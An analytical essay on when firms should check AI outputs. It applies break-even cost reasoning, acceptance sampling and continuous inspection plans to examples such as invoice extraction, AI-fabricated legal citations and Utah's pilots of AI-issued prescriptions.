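Air Canada's case shows how small a firm's share of the loss can be. If one misled passenger in 50 pursued the airline as far as Moffatt did, a wrong answer would cost it about C$16 on average in awards. It would also keep the full fares of the other 49, some of whom would not have flown at that price, so the error could even earn it money. The fares only move money from passengers to the airline, so society's losses are the wasted time and the trips people would not have taken at the full fare.

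In court, the opposing side is often the first to spend time on an escaped error. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, which Charlotin summarises, a woman without a lawyer cited four nonexistent cases in her arguments to the same Canadian tribunal. The owner of the opposing business tried to research them. The tribunal observed that a language model can quickly produce long submissions, while the other party needs far more effort to work out which cases are real. It awarded the business C$500 for the owner's time.

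Larger awards of this kind shift some of the loss back to whoever caused it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, after he had given them "the runaround" when they tried to collect (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). An award doesn't help if the offender doesn't pay, and the lead lawyer in the winery case had still not paid his $15,500 fine six months after the order.

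### A model of unverified deployment

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that these incentives will affect more and more work. Their model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the output. The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether the output was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years. Experienced experts can judge an output sooner, but they earn more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

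A firm automates a task once the AI costs less than a person. It can afford to verify the output only if verification costs less than the most it would pay for safety. Suppose a person does a task for $50, verification costs $30, and the firm would pay at most $20 for safety. While the AI costs $80, the person keeps the work. When more computing power brings the AI's cost down to $40, the firm automates the task and nobody verifies the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this combination the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect it to grow because computing power increases faster than human experience.

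They also expect automation to reduce the supply of experts, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over first. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) calls the result a market failure in which firms keep the gains from unverified AI while the risk spreads to everyone else.

Unverified AI work can be worse than checked work and still be worth having. At the invoice firm, 95% of unchecked invoices are right. Each unchecked invoice costs $5.10, including losses from errors, compared with $7.02 for manual entry. This makes it easy to question the model's assumption that unverified work adds nothing to useful output and is a source of waste and risk.

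The model also divides tasks into those that people can afford to verify and those that they cannot, using a budget that does not depend on the error rate. For the invoice firm, however, a check is worth at most pd(L − r), which falls from $4 at an error rate of 5% to 80 cents at 1%. If AI models improve, some firms will stop checking because few errors remain. A rise in unverified work could therefore reflect either recklessness or better AI models, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

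Catalini, Hui and Wu multiply the expert's wage by the delay because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until the truth emerges. This describes an investor well, but a clerk can compare an invoice with the original in a few minutes, even if the supplier would take months to complain. For invoices, a long delay mostly raises L and doesn't change the cost of the check.

The paper's main measure, the "measurability gap", has a further problem. The gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can verify cheaply. Suppose AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can cheaply verify only the other half. The gap is then zero, even though nobody verifies any of the AI's work. The gap alone therefore cannot show how much AI work goes unchecked, although the paper's model uses it to determine the verifiable share.

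Finally, human time is the bottleneck in the model. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini calls using AI to check AI a source of false confidence, because two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. How often they do so must be measured and probably differs between tasks.

The prediction that firms will check too little holds up against most of these objections, because it assumes only that a firm pays less than the full loss from its errors. The invoice firm, for example, pays only half the loss when suppliers bear the rest.

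### Liability, insurance and mandatory review

If the law makes the invoice firm pay for all the harm its errors cause, its threshold falls from 5.1% back to 2.5%. The firm can then decide for itself whether to check, buy a better model or enter the invoices by hand. Rivers took this approach to Air Canada, which had suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers replied that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Willison (2026) quotes a similar argument about AI agents, that companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software if they had to pay for an employee's mistakes but could avoid paying for the same mistakes by blaming faulty AI.

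Liability is a weaker incentive when victims do not notice the harm or do not think a claim is worth the trouble. If only one victim in four files a claim, a firm that pays each claimant exactly what they lost still pays only a quarter of the total loss. Limits on liability also weaken the incentive. If the invoice firm had to pay at most $100,000 for the $1 million disaster, the disaster would add $10 to its L instead of $100, and its threshold would be about 2.3% instead of 1.25%. Deloitte's letters to the Australian department include a notice that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits its liability. Bankruptcy has the same effect as a limit, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has.

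Insurance helps a firm survive a rare large loss, but its effect on checking depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the invoice firm has a model with a 2% error rate and insures itself against the $1 million disaster. The expected cost of disasters is $20,000 a month with no checks and $4,000 with a full check. If the premium equals this expected cost, a full check costs $20,000 and saves $32,000, half in premiums and half in ordinary losses. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, a full check saves only the $16,000 in ordinary losses, so the firm stops checking. An insurer can prevent this by inspecting the firm's procedures or making checks a condition of cover.

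A vendor can also sell AI work with a promise to pay for its errors, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". The vendor would then bear L and have a reason to find the cheapest mix of better models and checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend that policymakers invest public money in verification and adopt liability rules that make firms pay for rare large losses.

Some courts require a check whatever the error rate. A notice from the Oregon Judicial Department requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a court filing to verify that every cited case exists and that every quotation appears in the case cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A California appeals court goes further and wants the responsible lawyer to have personally read every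 authority in a filing.

The case for such rules is strong in law because looking up a citation is cheap and much of the loss from a bad one falls on clients, opponents and judges. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. Newer tools may do better, but if 17% of citations were wrong and a perfect check cost $25, checking would be worthwhile whenever a bad citation caused an average loss of more than about $147. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied, so they may be too unpredictable to replace a rule.

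The same rule would be wasteful for work with few errors. If the invoice firm's error rate fell to 0.5%, a compulsory full check would cost $20,000 a month and save $4,000, or $8,000 if L included the rare disaster. The rule would also weaken the firm's reason to buy a better model. If a new model cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, a firm free to stop checking would save $2.08 per invoice by switching, but a firm required to check everything would save only 88 cents. A vendor charging an extra dollar per invoice for the new model would lose the sale because of the rule.

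Requiring a review also does not ensure that it is careful. Vaquill's tracker includes lawyers who signed filings without reading them, and a cursory review takes time but catches few errors. Checking is harder for some people than for others. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that people who represent themselves in court stand to gain the most from AI but lack access to commercial legal databases. Such litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database. A check that takes a lawyer two minutes may take them an afternoon, so free access to case law might prevent more errors than another requirement to verify.

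Some rules are less rigid. Under the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they used AI but decided existing rules were sufficient. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years from a firm that had already filed invented cases. Regulators could similarly require a full check until a firm has measured its error rate, and afterwards only where the rate is above a threshold based on the losses of everyone affected.

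## What checking a sample can and cannot do

A firm can measure its error rate by checking a random sample of its outputs, but this removes few errors. If the invoice firm checks 5% of its 10,000 invoices, an average of 25 of those 500 will be wrong. The clerk, who catches 80% of errors, finds 20 of them, and the other 480 wrong invoices go into use. Even a perfect clerk would find only 25. Checking the sample cuts the monthly bill from $51,000 with no checks to $50,000, while a full check cuts it to $31,000.

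The firm may also learn nothing from the sample about the other 9,500 invoices. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that when a stable process has a known error rate, the number of errors in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. Suppose every invoice has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the clerk finds 40 errors one month instead of the usual 20, the expected number among the rest is still 475, just as a run of heads does not change the next toss of a coin. The higher count therefore gives the firm no extra reason to check the rest.

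Sampling saves money when the error rate is unknown or changes. Suppose the firm's error rate is 1% in half of all months and 8% in the other half, and the firm cannot tell in advance which rate a month will have. Without a sample, its cheapest policy is to check everything, at an average cost of $29,900 a month. If the clerk instead checks 200 invoices first and continues only after finding five or more errors, the average cost falls to about $24,200. With this rule, the clerk checks everything in only about 2% of the low-error months and stops after the sample in less than 1% of the high-error months. The firm would pay $23,900 on average if it always knew the rate.

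Almost all of that saving comes from changing what the firm does next. A firm has little reason to take a sample if it would treat the rest of its invoices the same way whatever the clerk found. Besides starting or stopping a full check, the firm can repair the process after a bad sample, for example by rewriting the model's instructions or replacing a scanner. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, counted information about the production process as a major purpose of inspection and recommended changing the inspection plan as that information came in.

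### How many clean checks are enough

The invoice firm needs to know whether its error rate is below the break-even rate of 2.5%. Suppose the clerk checks n random invoices and finds no errors. If the true rate were 2.5%, the chance of this would be:

0.975^n

This chance first drops below 5% when n is 119, so after 119 checks without an error, the firm can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2.5%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 2.5% or more, at most one sample of this size in 20 would contain no errors. For larger samples, three divided by the number of checks closely approximates the upper limit, so 300 checks without an error support a rate below about 1%.

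The calculation needs a random sample. A clerk who picks out suspicious invoices will find more errors, but the share of errors among them will not represent the whole batch. The calculation also needs the right formula. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal distribution, gives a margin of zero when a sample contains no errors, so 119 clean checks would wrongly imply that the model never errs. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly advise against this method when errors are rare. They recommend exact intervals, which may require slightly more checks than necessary but do not have this flaw.

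Overlooked errors weaken the claim. If the clerk missed one wrong invoice among the 119, the sample contained one error, and the upper limit rises from 2.5% to 3.9%. The firm can allow for missed errors if it knows the clerk's detection rate. If the true error rate is 2.5%, a clerk who catches 80% of errors will find them in 2% of invoices, so the firm needs 149 clean checks instead of 119. If the clerk catches only 40%, the firm needs 299. A clerk who barely looks at the invoices will also report a clean sample, so the firm has to measure the detection rate separately, for example by planting errors.

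A second difficulty is that a good model often fails a test that permits no errors. Even with a perfect checker, a model with an error rate of 1% has a 30% chance of getting through 119 checks without an error. The firm can permit some errors if it takes a larger sample. Passing the test in any row of the next table gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%, assuming a perfect checker.

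| Errors permitted | Outputs to check | Chance that a model with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 5 | 418 | 76% |

For the invoice firm, moving from the first row to the last costs about $600 in extra checks. If a model with a 1% error rate fails the test and the firm therefore checks everything for a month, the firm wastes $12,000, so the larger sample is easily worth the money.

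### Plans for accepting or rejecting a batch

A firm that only has to decide what to do with a batch can use an acceptance plan of the kind Dodge and Romig designed, which does not require a precise estimate of the batch's error rate. The firm checks a sample, and if it contains no more than the permitted number of errors, the firm uses the rest of the batch unchecked. Otherwise it checks the whole batch.

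To design a plan, the firm chooses one error rate that it wants to accept nearly always and a higher one that it wants to reject nearly always. Suppose the invoice firm wants a batch with 1% errors to pass at least 95% of the time and a batch with 6% errors to pass at most 10% of the time. Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan that meets both conditions:

1. Start by permitting no errors.
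2. Find the largest sample that still lets the good batch pass often enough.
3. Find the smallest sample that stops the bad batch often enough.
4. If the second sample is no larger than the first, use it. Otherwise permit one more error and repeat the search.

If the firm permits two errors, no sample size meets both conditions, because the good batch passes often enough only in samples of up to 82 invoices and the bad batch is rejected often enough only in samples of at least 88. If it permits three errors, any sample from 110 to 137 meets both. The firm should therefore check 110 invoices and accept the batch if at most three are wrong.

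The table shows how often a batch passes under this plan at different error rates, first with a perfect checker and then with the firm's clerk.

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect checker | Chance of acceptance, clerk who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 70% | 82% |
| 4% | 35% | 53% |
| 6% | 10% | 22% |
| 8% | 2% | 7% |

The errors the clerk misses more than double the chance that a batch with a 6% error rate passes. The plan is also unreliable at moderately high error rates. At 4%, the firm would save $12,000 a month by checking every invoice, but the clerk accepts the batch about half the time. A firm has to check several hundred invoices to reliably distinguish a 4% error rate from a 1% rate.

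The 10% in the perfect checker's column is the chance that a bad batch passes. The chance that a passed batch is bad depends on how common bad batches are. If half of all batches are bad, with 6% errors, and the rest have 1%, about 9% of the accepted batches are bad. If only one batch in 20 is bad, the figure is about 0.5%. A firm with a long record of good batches can therefore rely more on a passed sample than a firm with a new model.

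Some plans need fewer checks. The clerk can stop as soon as the fourth error turns up, which takes about 67 invoices on average at an error rate of 6%. In double sampling, the clerk starts with a smaller sample and draws a second only if the first doesn't clearly show whether to accept or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with the same statistical guarantees.

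The study dealt with labels that people add to data for training AI, such as marks showing which words in a sentence are names. Labeling projects usually check only a small sample and seldom justify its size. As far as its authors knew, the study was the first to apply acceptance sampling to this work, some 80 years after factories adopted it. The same arithmetic works for AI outputs, and Utah's pass marks for AI prescriptions, discussed below, amount to acceptance plans.

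### Plans for a continuous stream of work

A firm that receives invoices every day may not want to wait for a complete batch before checking them. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a two-phase inspection plan for continuous production. The inspector checks every item until i items in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f of them (f here is not the false alarm rate). After finding a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

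Suppose i is 100, f is 5% and the checker is perfect. At an error rate of 1%, a run of 100 correct invoices takes about 173 invoices on average. The sampling phase then lasts an average of 2,000 invoices, because the checker looks at one in 20 and one in 100 is wrong. Over both phases, the checker inspects 273 of 2,173 invoices, or 13%. The general formula for the average share checked is:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

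If the checker misses some errors, the formula uses pd, the rate at which the checker finds errors, instead of the error rate p. The next table applies the plan to the invoice firm. Its last two columns are for the clerk who catches 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Share checked, perfect checker | Share checked, firm's clerk | Cost per invoice with the plan | Cost of the cheaper fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
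| 0.5% | 8% | 7% | $0.63 | $0.51 (no checks) |
| 1% | 13% | 11% | $1.15 | $1.02 (no checks) |
| 2.5% | 40% | 28% | $2.55 | $2.55 (either) |
| 5% | 90% | 76% | $3.59 | $3.10 (full check) |
| 8% | Over 99% | 98% | $3.87 | $3.76 (full check) |

If the error rate is constant, Dodge's plan costs at least as much as the better fixed policy, because the clerk spends some time in the wrong phase. In return, the plan protects the firm against choosing the wrong policy. If the firm's error rate alternated between long periods at 1% and at 8%, the plan would cost about $2.50 per invoice, compared with $2.99 for checking everything and $4.59 for checking nothing.

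The plan also detects a large change fairly quickly. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 8% during the sampling phase, the clerk would find the first error after about 310 invoices on average, or less than a day's work. About 25 wrong invoices would go into use by then. If the rate rose only to 3%, finding the first error would take more than 800 invoices on average, although a smaller share of those invoices would be wrong.

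In *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, Girshick (1948) pointed out that Dodge's plan requires a stable process. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz had published plans in 1945 that limit the average share of defects left after inspection, however the defects arise. Girshick developed a similar plan for the US Census Bureau, whose operators copied trade records onto punched cards, clerical work much like entering invoices.

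Under strict inspection in the Census plan, a checker looked at one card in every 20 until 16 were wrong. If this took at least 400 checks, the work was acceptable and the checker moved to one card in 50. If it took fewer, the bureau inspected every card for a stretch that depended on the shortfall. For example, if it took 300 checks, the shortfall was 100, so the bureau inspected all of the next 2,000 cards and then returned to strict sampling. Girshick calculated that at most 3.8% of cards would remain wrong on average, if the checkers found and corrected every error in the cards they looked at. The bureau set the limit this high to avoid extra inspection that it would rarely need, because it knew that its operators' average error rate almost never exceeded 2%.

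Girshick showed that if defects arrive in an unfavourable order, the quality after inspection can be "highly variable and spotty" even though the average stays within the set limit. A customer whose invoices all fall in a bad patch gets no benefit from a good average. Checking a larger fraction makes such patches smaller, but it takes more effort while the outputs are good.

The US military's sampling standard, MIL-STD-105, adjusted the level of inspection as quality changed. Under the 1963 version, inspectors moved from normal to tightened inspection after rejecting two of five consecutive batches, and moved back after accepting five in a row. A supplier could qualify for reduced inspection, with smaller samples, if ten batches in a row had been accepted and production was steady. If ten consecutive batches stayed on tightened inspection, inspection was to stop until the supplier improved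 the product.

Waiting for a second rejection reduces the risk of overreacting to bad luck. Suppose the invoice firm applies its plan to weekly batches, checking 110 invoices in each and permitting up to three errors, and that its checker makes no mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of two or more rejections in five weeks is only 0.6%. At 6%, the chance that the first two batches are both rejected is about 81%. If the firm keeps rejecting batches, it should follow an equivalent of the last military rule and stop paying for checks automatically, instead comparing their cost with that of switching models or entering the invoices by hand.

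### Clustered errors and model updates

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. In the earlier example of clustered errors, half of the firm's 1,000 poor scans are wrong and all its other invoices are right. A random sample of 110 invoices contains about 11 poor scans and five or six errors. Under the plan, the firm will usually reject the batch and check all 10,000 invoices, at a total cost of $31,000. If it instead checks only the poor scans, it pays $2,000 for checks, $800 for repairs and $10,200 for the errors that the clerk misses, a total of $13,000.

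The firm can find the difference by sampling each type separately. To be 95% confident that the error rate for good scans is below 2.5%, it needs 149 checks without an error, which cost $298. The poor scans need far fewer checks, because a clerk who looks at 20 of them will find about eight errors.

Dividing the invoices into more types quickly increases the number of checks. With 20 types, checking 149 of each takes 2,980 checks, about 30% of the month's invoices. A small type may need most of its invoices checked. If a supplier sends 100 invoices, a perfect checker has to check 63 and find no errors before the firm can be 95% confident that no more than two are wrong. It makes sense to group small suppliers whose invoices use the same layout or scanner, since the same fault is likely to affect all of them.

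Clusters also make a random-looking sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the clerk checks ten invoices from each of 12 suppliers and finds no errors. If errors were independent, the 120 checks would support an error rate below 2.5%. If the model instead gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices wrong, the clerk has in effect checked only 12 suppliers, and the upper limit on the share of suppliers the model misreads is 22%. Real invoices will usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians measure similarity within a group with a correlation from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.2 would make the 120 checks equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the upper limit would then be roughly 7%.

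Klie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a sampling unit large enough to contain errors that depend on each other, such as a whole sentence instead of a single name in it, or a whole image instead of a single object. For the invoice firm, the unit should be at least a whole invoice, since a model that confuses two columns may get every line wrong. Checking 120 lines from only six invoices is therefore a poor way to judge the month's work.

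After an update, the firm can no longer assume a constant error rate, even if errors within each version are independent. Finding no errors in the old version's invoices doesn't show that the new version is good enough, so the firm should go back to checking every invoice. Under Dodge's plan, with a required run of 100 correct invoices, the clerk would check about 154 invoices on average before going back to checking only a sample if the new model had a 1% error rate. Checking those invoices would cost the firm about $185 more than using them unchecked, which is a small price for finding out about a bad update early.

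The firm can also test an update before using it. It can run the new version on several hundred old invoices whose amounts the clerk has confirmed, and let a program compare the results. This needs almost no clerk time. But a test on old invoices won't catch problems with a new supplier's layout, and the firm can't test an update it doesn't know about. A firm that has stopped checking because its model is good should therefore still check a small random sample. At a 1% error rate, checking 200 invoices a month costs only $240 more than checking none.

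### Utah's AI prescription pilots

Utah has used full checks followed by sampling for AI prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI chooses among preapproved topical treatments. It does not prescribe oral medicines, and it passes more complicated cases to a human clinician. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

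ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's own description of the reviews. In the first stage, which lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which lasts at least eight weeks and covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a clinician. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

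Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the number of patients with full reviews to about 600.

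The first stage works like an acceptance plan. If each of the first 100 patients counts as one case, the 95% mark allows up to five disagreements. Nolla reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, the AI would pass about 79% of the time. It would pass 18% of the time if they disagreed with 8%, and about 6% of the time if they disagreed with 10%. The stage can therefore stop an AI that physicians often disagree with, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 4% disagreement rate from a 6% one.

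A separate Utah pilot has stricter thresholds. The company Legion uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. The physician and the AI must agree on more than 98% of these requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions are sent, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, the company moves to monthly random samples.

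| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing Legion's first stage | Chance of passing its second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

Legion's second stage distinguishes a 0.5% disagreement rate from a 2% rate very well, mostly because it uses 1,000 cases. The state's first renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, had a much higher disagreement rate. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but an AI with a 9% disagreement rate would almost certainly fail Legion's first stage.

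The physicians' marks mainly measure how often a physician would have decided differently from the AI. A disagreement is not necessarily an error by the AI, and most errors do little harm. An early update on the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and rates the risk from the disagreements between none and "minor-to-moderate". Physicians can also approve poor recommendations, which raises the agreement rate and makes the AI look better than it is.

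Samples measure rare harms much less well. Suppose serious harm occurs independently in one patient in 1,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients suffers it, so Nolla would very probably meet its first-stage condition of no serious adverse events. The next table gives the chance of seeing no serious harm for several rates and numbers of patients. The last column is for 1,250 patients, the number whose cases Doctronic's physicians are to review in full.

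| True rate of serious harm | None in 100 patients | None in 500 patients | None in 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 88% |

If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. For 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%, and for 1,250 it is 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious harm, as with the invoice firm's rare disasters. Nolla would also have to follow each patient long enough for the harm to appear.

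Fadul also pointed to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested before the launch. A test of that size can measure the agreement rate very precisely. But if the reported 96% agreement comes from those cases, clinicians disagreed with as many as 400 recommendations. The company would have to know what happened to patients to say how many of those recommendations were dangerous.

The harm may also be concentrated in a few patients. If a treatment is unsafe for one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first stage includes no such patient. Doctronic's pilot spreads its reviews even more thinly. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 medicines. If each patient renews one medicine, 250 patients average about 1.3 per medicine, and 1,250 patients average 6.5. Common medicines will have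 many more patients than average, and some rare ones will probably have none.

Sources also differ on what the 250 reviews cover. Fortune (2026) describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients processed by the system. If every medicine were its own category, the rule Fortune describes would require 48,000 reviews. Reviewing 250 cases for each group of medicines with similar risks would be a reasonable compromise, because an AI that handles asthma inhalers well may still overlook a missing blood test for a heart medicine.

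The timing of a review also limits what it can prevent. In Nolla's first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. A review after treatment starts can only shorten the treatment, so it avoids less of the loss L. In the third stage, a 10% sample misses nine out of ten bad prescriptions, and Nolla depends on patients to report side effects. Its weekly check-ins should help with the harms that patients notice, and these reports are likely to reveal more rare harms than the random sample. The sample is mainly useful for showing whether the agreement rate has changed. If the disagreement rate rose from 4% to 8%, a rule that permitted up to five disagreements in a monthly sample of 100 cases would detect the change 82% of the time.

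The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service, so Nolla has reason to take the remaining risk seriously. The narrow list of treatments probably contributes more to safety than a sample of any size. If the worst likely result of a wrong acne prescription is irritated skin, the reviewers mostly need to measure ordinary errors, and 600 patients are enough for that. If there were 24 disagreements among those patients, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate would be about 2.6% to 5.9%.

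That argument does not apply to other uses. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to include patients as young as 13, and he sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. The acne reviews would provide little evidence about the error rate or possible harm in treating either illness, so Nolla would need to start again with a physician approving every prescription.

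## Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong

The break-even rule also applies to a single output. At the invoice firm, checking an invoice is worthwhile when its own chance of being wrong is above the 2.5% threshold, whatever the average error rate is. If the firm can tell which invoices are above the threshold, it can check only those.

Suppose the firm can sort its 10,000 invoices into 8,000 safe ones, with an error rate of 1%, and 2,000 risky ones, with an error rate of 21%. The overall error rate is still 5%. If the clerk checks only the risky invoices, the average cost is $1.02 for a safe invoice and $6.62 for a risky one, which works out to $2.14 across all invoices. The average is $3.10 if the clerk checks every invoice and $5.10 if the clerk checks none. The next table shows the results as the clerk checks the risky invoices first and then the safe ones. The review share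 is the fraction of outputs that a person inspects.

| Review share | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | $5.10 |
| 10% | 168 | 332 | $3.62 |
| 20% | 336 | 164 | $2.14 |
| 60% | 368 | 132 | $2.62 |
| 100% | 400 | 100 | $3.10 |

The cheapest policy misses 164 errors, 64 more than checking every output would. Catching those 64 would take 8,000 more checks, at a cost of $250 per error, but each error caught saves only $100.

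### Chow's reject option

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where a program that sorts inputs into classes can reject a difficult case, passing it to a person instead of answering. In 1957, Chow worked out the best rule for when to reject, and he described the tradeoff between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, so the program should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. By the same rule, the invoice firm should use an invoice unchecked only if it is at least 97.5% likely to be right.

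Sometimes nobody can quantify the loss from a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the user limits the error rate among accepted outputs, and the program accepts as many as it can within that limit. Chow also solved the case where the limit applies to the share of rejections. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), that version suits an organisation with limited capacity to handle rejected cases.

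An error limit is easy to explain to an auditor, but it can waste money because it applies to an average. Suppose the invoice firm allowed an error rate of 2.5% among its unchecked invoices. It could leave about 650 risky invoices unchecked because the 8,000 safe ones would keep the average low. Checking each risky invoice would have saved $14.80, so the firm would lose about $9,600 a month while staying within its limit.

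A vendor can also meet almost any error limit by accepting very few outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore warns that accuracy among accepted outputs means little unless the vendor reports what share it accepted.

### Calibration and separation

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that are right. Among invoices with a score of 99%, for example, 99% should be right. A firm can test this on invoices whose correct amounts it knows. If 30 out of 1,000 invoices with a score of 99% are wrong, their error rate is 3%, and the firm should check such invoices despite their high score. It can also treat a score of 99% as 97% from then on.

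*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The invoice firm could similarly use one threshold for poor scans and another for digital files.

Besides being calibrated, scores have to separate right outputs from wrong ones. If the model gave every invoice a score of 95%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which invoices to check. Ahuja measured this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invoice firm's division into safe and risky invoices has a value of about 0.84.

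A much weaker score would save the firm nothing. If the 2,000 flagged invoices contained fewer than 300 of the 500 errors, the other 8,000 would have an error rate above 2.5%, so the firm should check them too. For a score that only separates a flagged fifth of the invoices from the rest, this happens when the AUC is below about 0.71.

Many models' own scores are close to that point or below it. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. They used each model's stated confidence and how often it repeated its answer when asked five times. Both signals measured between 0.54 and 0.74. Asking repeatedly did not help much because the models often gave the same wrong value every time. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tried the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it writes, which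 measured 0.705 on an invoice benchmark where leading models got 26% of the fields wrong.

Evidence from outside the model works much better than the model's own scores. Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC trained a small program to combine several clues: whether the text is legible, whether the value sits where that field usually appears on similar documents, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second model gives the same answer. The combined score measured between 0.91 and nearly 1. With at most 10% errors among the accepted fields, it let 49% to 72% of fields through without review, compared with 0.1% to 7% for the models' own scores.

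These results don't mean that half of all invoices could skip review. A 10% limit is four times the invoice firm's break-even rate, and a stricter limit would let fewer fields through. An invoice can also skip review only if all its fields pass. If an invoice had ten fields and each had an independent 60% chance of passing, only about one invoice in 165 would pass completely. The clerk would still open nearly every invoice but would read only about four fields in each. In practice, approvals probably cluster on the same invoices, because a clear scan helps every field on the page, so more invoices would pass completely.

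### Setting the threshold in advance

A firm has to set its threshold using old outputs and then apply it to new ones. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows how this goes wrong. In a hard test, Claude Sonnet 5 extracted fields from the text of shop receipts, and only 49% of the fields were marked correct. The usual method picks the lowest threshold that keeps errors on old data within a set limit, in this case 10%.

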